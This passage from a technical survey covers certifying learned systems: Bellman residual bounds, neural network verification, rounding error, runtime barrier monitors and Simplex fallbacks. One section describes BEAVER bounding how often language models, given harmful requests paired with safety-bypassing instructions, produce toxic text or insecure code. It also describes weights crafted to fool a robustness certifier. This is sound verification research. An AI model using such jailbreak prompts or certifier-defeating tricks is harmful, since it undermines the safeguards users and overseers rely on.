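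A safety margin can absorb part of the model error. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict how close a vehicle will come to a collision under the worst possible disturbance. To make the prediction err on the low side, they train the residual to stay below −ε instead of near zero. If it does so everywhere, the prediction is still on the safe side when the model's rate of change of the value is off by up to ε. But with τ seconds left, even the ideal solution with this margin may lie ετ below the true value, so the vehicle will treat some safe states as unsafe.

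### Every state in the region counts

All these bounds use the largest residual over a region, but training reduces the average residual over sampled states, which is much weaker evidence. *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* (2016) bounds the average loss by the average residual of the policy's own value function, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) and by the largest ratio of how often the optimal policy visits a state to how often the sample contains it. If the optimal policy spends 10 per cent of its discounted time in states that make up 0.1 per cent of the sample, this ratio is at least 100. An average residual of 0.01 with γ = 0.9 then gives a bound of 10 or more. One usually cannot compute the ratio, because it depends on the unknown optimal policy.

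Random transitions cause another difficulty, because a program cannot compute the average E V̂(s′) exactly from a few sampled next states. Maillard and colleagues point out that a function with zero measured residual can therefore have a large true residual, even at the sampled states. They prove that the discrepancy shrinks like 1/√n with n samples, but only for the average squared residual of linear models, and only with high probability.

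Kim and colleagues give an example of what sampling can miss. A point moves along a line at a speed of at most 1, and the goal is to end as close to zero as possible. The true value is the smallest final distance from zero that the point can achieve. With time τ left, this is |x| − τ, or zero if the point can reach zero in time. Using |x| − τ in every case satisfies the equation everywhere except at x = 0, but it gives negative distances. Every network trained on the ordinary residual converged to this wrong solution, with a value error of 0.5 even though the sampled residuals were about 0.001. A smooth network rounds off the kink at zero, so its residual is large there, but only on an interval too narrow for the samples to hit.

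Their difference equation makes the defect easier to find by spreading it over a band of width 2h. Even so, the error stayed between 0.41 and 0.49 until they placed 30 per cent of the samples near the kink, which reduced it to between 0.07 and 0.10.

As with the heated rod, a proven limit on the residual's slope would rule out such gaps between samples, but the number of samples needed grows rapidly with the number of state variables. A spacing of 0.01 takes about 10,000 points on a unit square. A robot arm with six joints has twelve state variables, six angles and six velocities, and the same spacing would take about 10²⁴ points. Kim and colleagues train a controller for a system with 1,024 state variables, and its error is small. They know this without computing a certificate because they chose the solution first and built the cost function around it.

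Some problems have special structure that makes the enumeration unnecessary. *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2013) treats problems in which each variable depends on only a few others. Its program computes the largest residual exactly and returns the state where it occurs, which shows where the value function needs improvement.

### What a program can compute for the current state

While a policy runs, the program can easily evaluate the residual at the current state if the model is known and there are few actions. That residual alone does not bound the error in V̂ at that state, because the error also depends on the discounted residuals at all the states that follow. For example, if the residual is zero at s but V̂ is off by 1 at the only possible next state, then V̂ is off by γ at s.

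One solution is to divide the work as the reduced basis method does. A verifier proves ε for the whole region in advance. At runtime, the program checks that the state lies in the region and evaluates V̂ once, which gives limits such as the 95.2 and 105.3 above. These limits are specific to the individual state, although ε is the same throughout the region.

Another way is to simulate the policy. With a deterministic model, γ = 0.9 and costs between 0 and 1, the first 100 steps determine the policy's total cost to within 0.0003. The program does not have to check any region, but the simulation does not show how much less another policy would cost. For that, the program needs a lower bound on the optimal cost.

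An error certificate is also possible in *model predictive control*, where a controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. Suppose the state is 1, an action u moves it to x = 1 + u, and the cost is x² + u². A network outputs u = −0.4, which has cost 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. A second network outputs a multiplier λ = 0.9 for violations of the rule x = 1 + u. If x and u could take any values and λ(1 + u − x) were added to the cost, the lowest possible total would be λ − λ²/2 = 0.495. The added term is zero for every plan that obeys the rule, so no such plan can cost less than 0.495. The cost of the first network's action is therefore at most 0.025 above the minimum, which is actually 0.5.

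*Near-Optimal Rapid MPC using Neural Networks* (2019) uses this check at every time step. The controller applies the network's action if the plan satisfies the constraints and the gap is below a chosen limit, and otherwise calls a backup controller. An earlier version, *Safe and Near-Optimal Policy Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2019), also uses sampled states to bound in advance how often the backup will run. The dual variable λ is a witness in the sense of certifying algorithms, because the check is valid regardless of how the plan and λ were produced. The certificate covers only the planned steps as the model predicts them, and for some non-convex problems no choice of λ brings the gap close to zero.

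A conventional planner can also monitor itself without a second network. *Stability of Constrained Adaptive Model Predictive Control Algorithms* (2011) uses an estimate by Grüne and Pannek that divides the fall in planned cost during a step by the cost of that step. If the planned cost falls from 10 to 9.1 during a step that costs 1, the ratio is 0.9. If the ratio never drops below 0.9, the total cost is at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times the optimum. This is the inequality from Liu's proof, with the ratio in place of 1 − ε. But *Horizon Adaptation for Nonlinear Model Predictive Controllers with guaranteed Degree of Suboptimality* (2011) notes that the new planned cost is available only after the step. The estimate therefore comes too late to stop a bad action, and it does not cover later steps.

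### Optimal for the written cost

Each of these certificates compares the policy with the optimum for the cost that someone wrote down. They don't check whether that cost expresses what people want, and even a sensible cost can make a small loss misleading. Singh and Yee warn that with strong discounting, a policy that reaches its goal and one that never does can have almost the same value. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away. At the start, that reward is worth 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. A policy that never moves therefore loses only about 0.005, far less than the 0.18 that a largest residual of 0.01 would allow.

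## Bounds on what a network can output

For most networks, no equation defines the right output. But a trained network is itself an explicit formula, so one can prove which outputs it can produce. *Neural network verification* takes a network, a set of inputs and a specification, and tries either to prove that the output meets the specification for every input in the set or to find a *counterexample*, an input in the set whose output violates the specification.

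*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard test case called ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five numbers that describe the encounter. The input set could be all encounters in which another aircraft approaches from the left, and the specification could forbid the advice to turn left. There are infinitely many such encounters, so covering them all requires a proof rather than testing. The proof gives an a priori bound.

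### Intervals and lines

Many networks alternate between weighted sums and a simple nonlinear function. The most common such function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Two neurons are enough to show the difficulty. Let

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1.

When x is negative, the second term is zero and y = x + 1. When x is zero or more, y = (x + 1) − x = 1. The output therefore ranges over [0, 1].

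*Interval bound propagation* computes an interval for every neuron, layer by layer. Here ReLU(x + 1) lies in [0, 2] and ReLU(x) in [0, 1], so the method bounds their difference by [−1, 2]. This bound is sound but three times as wide as the true range, because the method, like ordinary interval arithmetic, treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated.

*Linear relaxation* keeps track of x by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. CROWN is a widely used method of this kind. In the example, x + 1 is never negative, so ReLU(x + 1) is simply x + 1. ReLU(x) lies below (x + 1)/2, the straight line joining its end points, and above the line αx for any slope α between 0 and 1. Since y subtracts ReLU(x), the upper line gives the lower bound on y, and the other way round:

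(x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 ≤ y ≤ (x + 1) − αx.

The left side equals (x + 1)/2, which is at least 0. With α = 1, the right side is 1 for every x, so the bounds are exactly [0, 1].

With α = 0 the upper bound would have been 2. Because the bound depends on the slopes, a later version, α-CROWN, tunes them by gradient ascent, the same kind of procedure used to train networks. Every allowed slope gives a sound bound, so the tuning itself needs no proof.

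In a deeper network, the program works backwards from the output and replaces each ReLU with one of its lines until only the inputs remain. The sign of each coefficient determines which line to use. The result is a linear function of the inputs, whose largest value over a box is at a corner.

### Splitting into cases

Linear bounds are not always tight enough. If we change x + 1 to x + 0.5 in the example, the true range is [0, 0.5], but even the best slopes only give [−0.25, 0.75]. A verifier could not prove y ≥ −0.1 from these bounds.

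*Branch and bound* splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. For negative x, ReLU(x) is zero, so y = ReLU(x + 0.5), which lies between 0 and 0.5. For all other x, y is 0.5. Together the two cases give the true range, 0 to 0.5. In a larger problem, the program keeps splitting only the cases whose bounds don't yet show whether the specification holds.

Splitting the input ranges works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. A small 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072, and halving each range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. For images, verifiers usually split on neurons instead, with one case where the neuron's sum is positive and one where it is negative. The neuron is linear in each case, but k undecided neurons can still lead to 2ᵏ cases.

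One can also hand the problem to an exact solver. Suppose a neuron's sum z lies between −1 and 1. Its output v = ReLU(z) is then the only number that satisfies

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ d and v ≤ z + 1 − d

for some d that is either 0 or 1. With d = 1 the conditions force v = z, and with d = 0 they force v = 0. A problem with such yes-or-no variables is a *mixed-integer program*, for which standard software exists. If d may also take values in between, adding the last two conditions gives v ≤ (z + 1)/2, the upper line from before.

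A verifier is *complete* if it settles every case given enough time. Exact solvers are complete, as is branch and bound on ReLU neurons. A single pass with interval or linear bounds is incomplete because it may end without an answer.

Verification can take a very long time. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that it is NP-hard. A method that was fast for every network would therefore also give a fast way to solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows one.

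Exact verification is hard because a network can encode *3-SAT*, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and this clause becomes the neuron ReLU(c − a − b). For inputs of 0 and 1, the neuron outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 otherwise. Two more neurons per variable compute ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes all these terms zero satisfies every clause, so a verifier that can always decide whether such an input exists can decide 3-SAT. Since a proposed counterexample is also easy to check, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

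This limit concerns the worst case. The competition included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four of the 13 tools solved all 100.

### What verifiers can prove now

The table gives results for the winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. It ran on a cloud machine with one GPU. The time limits are averages per property.

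| Network | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 2 min | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 images | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Power-grid predictions | 4,000–680,000 | 10 min | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
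| VGG-16, ImageNet images | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Progress on ACAS Xu has been large. When researchers first tried these properties, the runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network's properties are to prove. For VGG-16, the largest network, α,β-CROWN proved 15 properties in 9 to 26 seconds each and the other three in about 18 minutes each. The vision transformers are roughly 2,000 times smaller, yet 77 of their properties remained unresolved. Their attention layers contain nonlinear functions that are harder to bound than ReLU, while some of the VGG-16 properties allow only a single pixel to change. The success rates are also not directly comparable, because the transformer and CIFAR-100 problem sets exclude the cases that plain CROWN can prove.

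Training can make a network easier to verify, but it also lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report on networks trained this way for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary classifiers label more than 95 per cent of the test images correctly. The network that was easiest to verify for changes of up to 2/255 in every pixel value labels 83.5 per cent correctly. For 66.0 per cent, α,β-CROWN could also prove that no such change alters the label, and 6.6 per cent were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each. For changes of up to 8/255, the best figures are 57 per cent accuracy and 35 per cent proved.

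The power-grid problem is the closest to an error certificate. Its networks predict how to run a grid for given loads, and the prediction should obey physical constraints, such as the power arriving at each junction being equal to the power leaving it. The network is extended to calculate violations of these constraints, so a bound on its output is a bound on the residual for every load in the set. Bounding the error of the prediction would still require a stability constant. A prediction that meets all the constraints may also cost more than the best solution.

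Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but the competition requires no comparable evidence when a tool reports a property as proved. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, taking about a second each, while no other tool reported more than 123. Very few of these problems have a known counterexample, so false proofs would rarely be detected. Elsewhere in the competition, the organisers counted ten ACT results as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such result. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months, mostly by instructing an AI coding agent. As a long-term goal, Ladner and colleagues propose requiring tools to supply proofs that a small checker could test.

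### The label does not change nearby

Most of the image properties in the table concern *local robustness*. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) defines a network as robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input within distance ε of x.

For this property there is a check fast enough to run with every output. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. Let the margin m be the gap between the highest score and another one, and let L be a proven Lipschitz constant for that gap. Moving the input by at most ε changes the gap by at most Lε, so the label cannot switch to the other class if

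m > Lε.

With scores of 5.0 and 3.2, the margin is 1.8. If L = 4 and ε = 0.3, then Lε = 1.2, which is less than the margin, so the check succeeds. It would succeed for any ε below 1.8/4 = 0.45.

The program computes L once, by multiplying together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a vector. Checking an input then takes only milliseconds. Murray cites work that applies such checks to networks with billions of parameters. However, L is often too large, because there may be no single input that every layer stretches by its largest factor.

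The certified radius m/L proves that the label does not change for nearby inputs, but not that the label is right. Like the error bound ‖r‖/σ for a linear system, it divides a number computed from the output by a proven constant. However, the residual r measures how badly the output fails an equation, while the margin m measures only how clearly the network prefers one label. For example, a network that labels every image "cat" is robust at every input and for every ε, even though it mislabels every image of a dog.

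Robustness can help with correctness if someone already knows the right label for x. For example, if a person has confirmed that a photograph shows a stop sign, and the network classifies it as one and is robust there, then the network also recognises the sign in every photograph within distance ε. This conclusion does not extend to a new image that is far from every labelled one. Researchers therefore report the share of test images that are both certified and correctly classified, which they can compute only where they have labels.

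### Rounding inside the network

Every network has an exact reference for one kind of error, the rounding error that arises when a computer evaluates the network. The reference is the output of the same network in exact arithmetic, which is the right answer only in this narrow sense.

Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, adapt the classical theory of rounding to this case. The *forward error* is the relative difference between the computed output and the exact one. The *backward error* is the smallest relative change to the weights and inputs for which the computed output would be exactly right. To first order,

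forward error ≤ condition number × backward error,

where the condition number measures how sensitive the output is to such changes. In the same way, the candidate (2, 0) for two nearly parallel lines had a small backward error and a large forward error.

For a ReLU layer with n inputs, the computed result is the exact result of a layer whose weights differ by a relative amount, the backward error, of at most nu/(1 − nu), where u is the largest relative rounding error of one operation. In single precision, u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a layer with 1,000 inputs has a backward error of at most about 0.00006. With a condition number of 100, the output would be off by at most about 0.6 per cent.

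In half precision, u is about 0.0005 and the same formula allows the weights to change by 95 per cent, which is too much to be useful. The formula assumes that all the rounding errors push in the same direction. If they behave like independent random errors with average zero, they partly cancel, and the bound grows with √n instead of n. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces the allowed change to about 11 per cent, and the bound holds with a probability above 99.8 per cent. Randomised rounding satisfies the assumption about random errors, but ordinary rounding may not.

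Most verifiers ignore rounding and assume that the network runs in exact arithmetic. Murray tested whether this matters in practice, using a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that checks that m > Lε. The certifier calculates with exact fractions and has a machine-checked correctness proof, but the proof also assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic. Murray found certified images for which the real network changes its label within the certified distance. For ordinary networks, these failures occurred only at distances of about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter, and a search at the distances people normally use found none.

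Someone who controls the weights can make the failures much worse. In a network that reads handwritten digits, Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron of the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. But single-precision numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so the addition rounds away much of the information in the original values. The altered network classified 98.33 per cent of test images correctly, down from 98.40 per cent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the certified distance that gets a different label. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, Murray found such images for 370 of the certified images, or 7.9 per cent.

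Rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so a larger L would not fix this. Murray bounds the rounding error separately, over all inputs within distance ε, and requires the margin to exceed Lε plus this bound. The new check still takes milliseconds and rejects every certificate that the counterexamples had refuted. It rejects few correct certificates except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recover most of those lost. Murray proved the theory with a proof assistant, but the program that runs the check is separate and unverified.

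The competition also had to account for rounding. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, a counterexample has to satisfy the input limits exactly. If its output violates the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets its points, but the result does not count against a tool that proved the property.

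### The replies of a language model

Language models have too many possible inputs to test one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 *tokens* (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model would have to try all of them in the worst case. Methods that use the weights have so far covered only parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds how attention behaves in the first two of the twelve layers of GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, but does not yet bound the text that GPT-2 writes.

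*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a language model's reply to a given prompt passes a test, such as containing no private e-mail address. The same prompt can lead to many replies because the model computes a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one at random.

The program explores the replies as a tree, starting from the empty reply. At each step it takes the most probable branch that is still unresolved. If the branch is a complete reply, the program applies the test. Otherwise it runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token.

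Suppose the prompt asks for Anna's e-mail address. The first run gives a probability of 0.6 for "Unknown", 0.3 for the address and 0.1 for everything else, treating "Unknown" and the address as single tokens for simplicity. The program continues with "Unknown" and finds that the reply ends there with a total probability of 0.55. This reply passes the test. The program then continues with the address, where the reply ends with a total probability of 0.10 and fails. The other 0.35 is unresolved, so the probability of passing is at least 0.55, if all of the unresolved replies fail, and at most 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, if they all pass.

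The bounds hold after every step and never loosen, so one can stop at any time. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of exploration needs fewer runs of the model to resolve every branch above a chosen probability.

They tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The prompts combined requests likely to cause trouble with instructions designed to bypass safety training. They called a prompt risky if the reply had a probability below 0.9 of passing the test, and safe otherwise. Anna's prompt would still be undecided, but one more failing reply would be enough to call it risky. The table shows the results for 300 prompts per task.

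| Model | Toxic language: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

The BEAVER paper compares its method with a verifier that draws random replies and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. This verifier's bounds are also sound, but each sample requires a full reply, and repeated replies don't tighten the bounds. On toxic language, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts to be risky as the sampling verifier did, with less than a quarter of the model runs. On insecure code, it certified only 1.2 times as many.

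BEAVER's large advantage on toxic language probably comes partly from how the test defines failure. A reply fails as soon as any beginning of it is toxic, so BEAVER can reject all replies that share that beginning at once, while the sampling verifier subtracts only the probability of the single reply it drew.

Verifying one prompt takes about two minutes, even for replies of at most 32 tokens. Longer replies have far more branches, which Wadhwa and colleagues name as a main limit. They intend BEAVER for use before a model's release. Once the model is in use, it is much faster to apply the test directly to each reply the model writes. The bounds also depend on the test, which for toxic language was another neural network. If that network misjudges a reply, BEAVER miscounts it.

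BEAVER was also applied to two models that write out their reasoning before answering. In the code task, the code drafted in the reasoning sometimes passed the security test. In 22 per cent of these cases for one model and 49 per cent for the other, BEAVER proved that the final answer still had a more than 10 per cent chance of failing.

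## Checking a learned controller along the path it takes

The verifiers described so far bound what a network outputs in a single pass. A controller runs many times per second, and each action changes the state in which it chooses the next one, so an action can stay within its limits and still lead to a crash ten seconds later. Often nobody has specified an objective function from which to derive a Bellman equation, but people can usually say which states are unsafe, and this is enough for a different kind of certificate.

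A *barrier function* assigns a number B to every state of the system. If B meets three conditions, the system never enters an unsafe state:

1. B is at least zero at every starting state.
2. B is negative at every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B is at least zero, it falls at a rate of at most α(B), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

For example, when α(B) = B, the third condition prevents B from shrinking faster than e^(−t), so a B that starts above zero stays above zero.

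Suppose a car is driving at speed v towards a wall a distance d away, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². The car needs v²/10 metres to stop, so a suitable barrier function is B = d − v²/10, the distance left after full braking. When the car accelerates at u, B changes at the rate −v(1 + u/5). At 10 m/s and 30 metres from the wall, B is 20, and coasting lowers it by 10 per second, which the third condition allows. At 15 metres, B is only 5, and the car has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. The distance d alone would not work as a barrier function, because it is still positive one metre from the wall, where a car at 10 m/s can no longer stop in time.

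Wang and colleagues explain that a barrier function, like a Lyapunov function, replaces a statement about whole paths with a condition on single states. A program can evaluate this condition at any state, just as it can evaluate a residual. The condition certifies that the system stays safe, but it is an inequality that many actions satisfy, so it does not identify one correct action against which to measure an error.

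### Why checking every state is expensive

For complicated systems, engineers often train a neural network to serve as B, usually together with the controller, by penalising violations of the three conditions at sampled states. The trained network may still violate these conditions. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) tested a barrier function for a delivery drone, trained with an established method, and found that it met the third condition only 45 per cent of the time.

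Proving the conditions for every state would remedy this, but *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) describes that proof as the main bottleneck. The computation required grows with the size of the network and the number of state variables. Extending bound propagation to the network's slopes lets their program handle larger networks than earlier methods could, but it still has to cover the whole state space with small cells.

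*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) compares the computation needed to check the whole state space with that needed to check a single path. Suppose each of d state variables ranges from 0 to 1, and L is a Lipschitz constant for the barrier function and the system. A grid with spacing c/L is then fine enough to check the conditions to within a precision c. It has about (L/c)^d points over the whole space, but only about L/c along a path about as long as one side of the space. With L = 10, c = 0.1 and six state variables, that is 10¹² points for the whole space and 100 for the path.

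Checking only the path is the control version of an a posteriori bound, since it concerns the run at hand instead of every possible run. However, nobody knows the exact path before the system acts, so a check made in advance must cover a region that contains it. If that region is a tenth as wide as the state space in each direction, the grid in the example has 10⁶ points. This is a millionth as many as for the whole space, but 10,000 times as many as for the path.

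### A monitor that looks a few seconds ahead

Henzinger and colleagues build a monitor for barrier functions that are ReLU networks. It needs a model of the system and limits on the control inputs, but no access to the controller. At each time step, the monitor does the following:

1. It reads the current state.
2. It computes a region containing every state that the system could reach within a chosen time, whatever the controller does within its limits.
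3. If the region contains no unsafe state, the check passes.
4. Otherwise, it searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a point where B is zero.
5. Around that point the ReLU network is linear, so the monitor can test the barrier conditions there as a small set of linear inequalities.
6. It moves on to neighbouring linear pieces, where one neuron switches, until it has tested the part of the boundary B = 0 that lies in the region.
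7. If any test fails, it raises a warning.

The system keeps moving while each check runs, so to guarantee h seconds of warning, the monitor must look ahead by h plus two time steps and finish each check within one step. With h = 5 seconds and steps of 0.1 seconds, a check that starts at time 0 covers the system until 5.2 seconds. The next check finishes by 0.2 seconds, when 5 seconds of that period remain.

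The test case for the monitor was a simulated satellite that approaches another and must stay within its line of sight. The state consists of three relative positions and three relative velocities, and the controller acts every 100 milliseconds. A static verifier called SEEV proved two small barrier networks correct in 50 and 253 seconds. It took 6 seconds to show that a network with 16 layers was incorrect, but it had reached no result after two hours for one with 8 layers of 16 neurons.

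The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average for every network, even when it looked 200 steps ahead. This leaves a wide margin, but the guarantee requires every check to finish in time, which an average cannot show. On the two small networks, all 323 test runs passed. The table shows the results for the two larger ones.

| Lookahead | 8 layers: passed | 8 layers: failed | 16 layers: passed | 16 layers: failed |
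|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 steps (4 s) | 318 | 5 | 318 | 5 |
| 80 steps (8 s) | 292 | 26 | 292 | 31 |
| 120 steps (12 s) | 255 | 63 | 255 | 68 |
| 160 steps (16 s) | 199 | 113 | 199 | 124 |
| 200 steps (20 s) | 142 | 164 | 142 | 181 |

(For the network with 8 layers, up to 17 of the 323 runs are missing from the published counts.)

A failed check shows that the barrier conditions do not hold somewhere in the region ahead. For the 8-layer network, this settles the question SEEV left open by showing that the barrier function is wrong. But it does not show that the satellite was about to leave the line of sight. The region includes states the satellite will never visit, and the satellite may remain safe even if it passes through a state where the conditions fail. A longer lookahead does not change how the satellite flies, but it raises the number of failures from 5 to 164 because it covers more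 states.

The two larger networks passed the same number of runs at every lookahead, probably because these runs passed at step 3, before the monitor uses the barrier function. If so, the monitor found a fault in these two networks nearly every time it had to examine them, and the passes show only that no unsafe state was within reach.

### Handing over to a fallback

A warning is useful only if the system can still act on it. The standard arrangement for this is the *Simplex architecture*, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. It combines an unverified controller that performs well, a simpler verified controller as the fallback, and a decision module that switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and a second set of brakes.

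The difficult part is deciding when to switch. At 10 m/s, the car in the example needs 10 metres to stop. A monitor that predicts only half a second ahead would first detect the wall from about 5 metres away, and the car would hit it at 7 m/s despite full braking. The monitor therefore has to switch while the state is still *recoverable*, meaning that the fallback can keep the system safe from then on.

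*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) adds a margin for the worst that the unverified controller can do before the next check. If the car can accelerate at 3 m/s² and the checks are 0.1 seconds apart, B can fall by about 1.6 metres between checks, so the fallback must take over about 11.6 metres from the wall instead of 10. The design returns control to the unverified controller only once the margin is several times larger, which prevents constant switching.

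A filter can also correct the action instead of replacing the controller. Wang and colleagues describe filters that choose the action closest to the proposed one that still satisfies the barrier condition. If the controller proposes coasting when the car is 15 metres from the wall, such a filter makes the car brake at 2.5 m/s². Filtering gives smoother motion than switching, but it relies on B being a valid barrier function.

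The fallback can also be hard to verify. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid having to verify it by making it generate a complete plan at every step. The plan begins with the main controller's next action and ends in a state that is safe indefinitely, such as being stopped at the roadside. The decision module simulates the plan or computes the states the system could reach under it. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out its first action. If the check fails or takes too long, the module continues with the last plan that passed. The system always has a verified plan, provided it started with one and the model used for the check is accurate. Neither controller has to be trusted, because the plan serves as a witness that the system can stay safe.

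In the main test, neural networks steered 15 simulated F-16 aircraft across a circle. Two of the aircraft collided when the networks flew without the checks, but with the checks all 15 stayed at least 1,500 feet apart. The safe plans ended with the aircraft flying in circles that did not intersect.

### Learned models with a proven error

All of these checks predict where the system will go, and the model that makes the prediction may itself be a neural network. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, prove a limit ε on the difference between such a network N and the true dynamics f. The real system then obeys

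dx/dt = N(x) + d, where no component of d exceeds ε in size.

The model error is now a bounded disturbance, so a barrier function that works for N under every disturbance within that bound also works for the real system. In the car example, at 10 m/s, B changes by 1 for each metre of distance and by 2 for each m/s of speed. If ε is 0.1, the predicted rate of change of B can therefore be wrong by up to 0.1 · (1 + 2) = 0.3. To allow for this, the car has to brake at 2.65 m/s² instead of 2.5 m/s² when it is 15 metres from the wall.

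To prove ε, their program divides the state space into boxes. In each box it replaces f with a linear function plus a proven remainder, and a network verifier checks that N stays close enough. The program splits any box where the remainder is too large. It certified networks with three layers of 64 neurons for nine standard systems, taking 3 to 193 seconds each. An earlier method exceeded its one-hour limit on seven of the nine systems.

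One of their networks, which predicts 50 steps of a system's path, had a mean squared error of 0.002 on validation data, so its typical error was about 0.045. The program still found 1,955 inputs where the error exceeded 0.1. It also certified that the error stays below 0.1 on 97.2 per cent of the input space, so a controller could use the network there and a fallback elsewhere.

The number of boxes can again grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and the calculation requires f in a form that a program can bound, such as a formula or a larger network. As with any surrogate, the proven limit is relative to f, not to the real machine. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) computes reachable regions for learned models fast enough for a robot to use while planning, in tests with up to 72 dimensions.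 These regions contain the robot's real path only if the assumed limits on uncertainty are right.

### When nobody knows the dynamics

Even without a model of the system, a program can test the barrier conditions at states the system has already visited. Yu and colleagues estimate the rate of change of the barrier function B from two successive observations, 0.1 seconds apart. Their monitor flags each state where a condition fails, and they retrain the controller and B on the flagged states.

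Yu and colleagues tested this repair on the delivery drone, which flies among 1,024 others in a simulation. It raised the share of time that the drone kept clear of the others from 94.0 to 99.1 per cent. Retraining only on states where the drone was already too close to another achieved 96.6 per cent, which suggests that the barrier function adds useful information. But the third condition still failed about 9 per cent of the time after the repair, so the repaired function was not a valid barrier function either. Yu and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee a correct controller.

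*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a different, probabilistic guarantee for systems with random disturbances. Its barrier function has the opposite sign. The function is never negative, it is at least 1 at unsafe states, and its expected value must never rise. If it starts at 0.05, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 5 per cent.

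The monitor tests whether the expected value of the barrier function B does not rise. It keeps a score that starts at 1, and at each step it multiplies the score by 1 + λ · (change in B), having chosen λ before seeing the change. If λ is 2 and B rises from 0.30 to 0.35, the score grows by 10 per cent. The monitor raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. For a valid barrier function the score cannot grow on average, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, whatever the dynamics are.

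This limits false alarms but not missed ones, so the absence of an alarm does not prove that a run is safe. Cao and colleagues tested a robot arm with faults such as rotated commands or a constant push. The arm left its permitted area in 83 of 180 runs, and in 19 when alarms could stop it. In some of those 19 runs it left within 35 to 39 steps, before there was enough evidence to raise an alarm. The tests also used a lower alarm threshold early in each run, which raised the proven limit on false alarms from 10 to about 27 per cent. With the ordinary threshold, 40 runs ended outside the area. When alarms could stop the arm, it completed its task in only about 6 per cent of the faulty runs.

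## Statistical guarantees from calibration data

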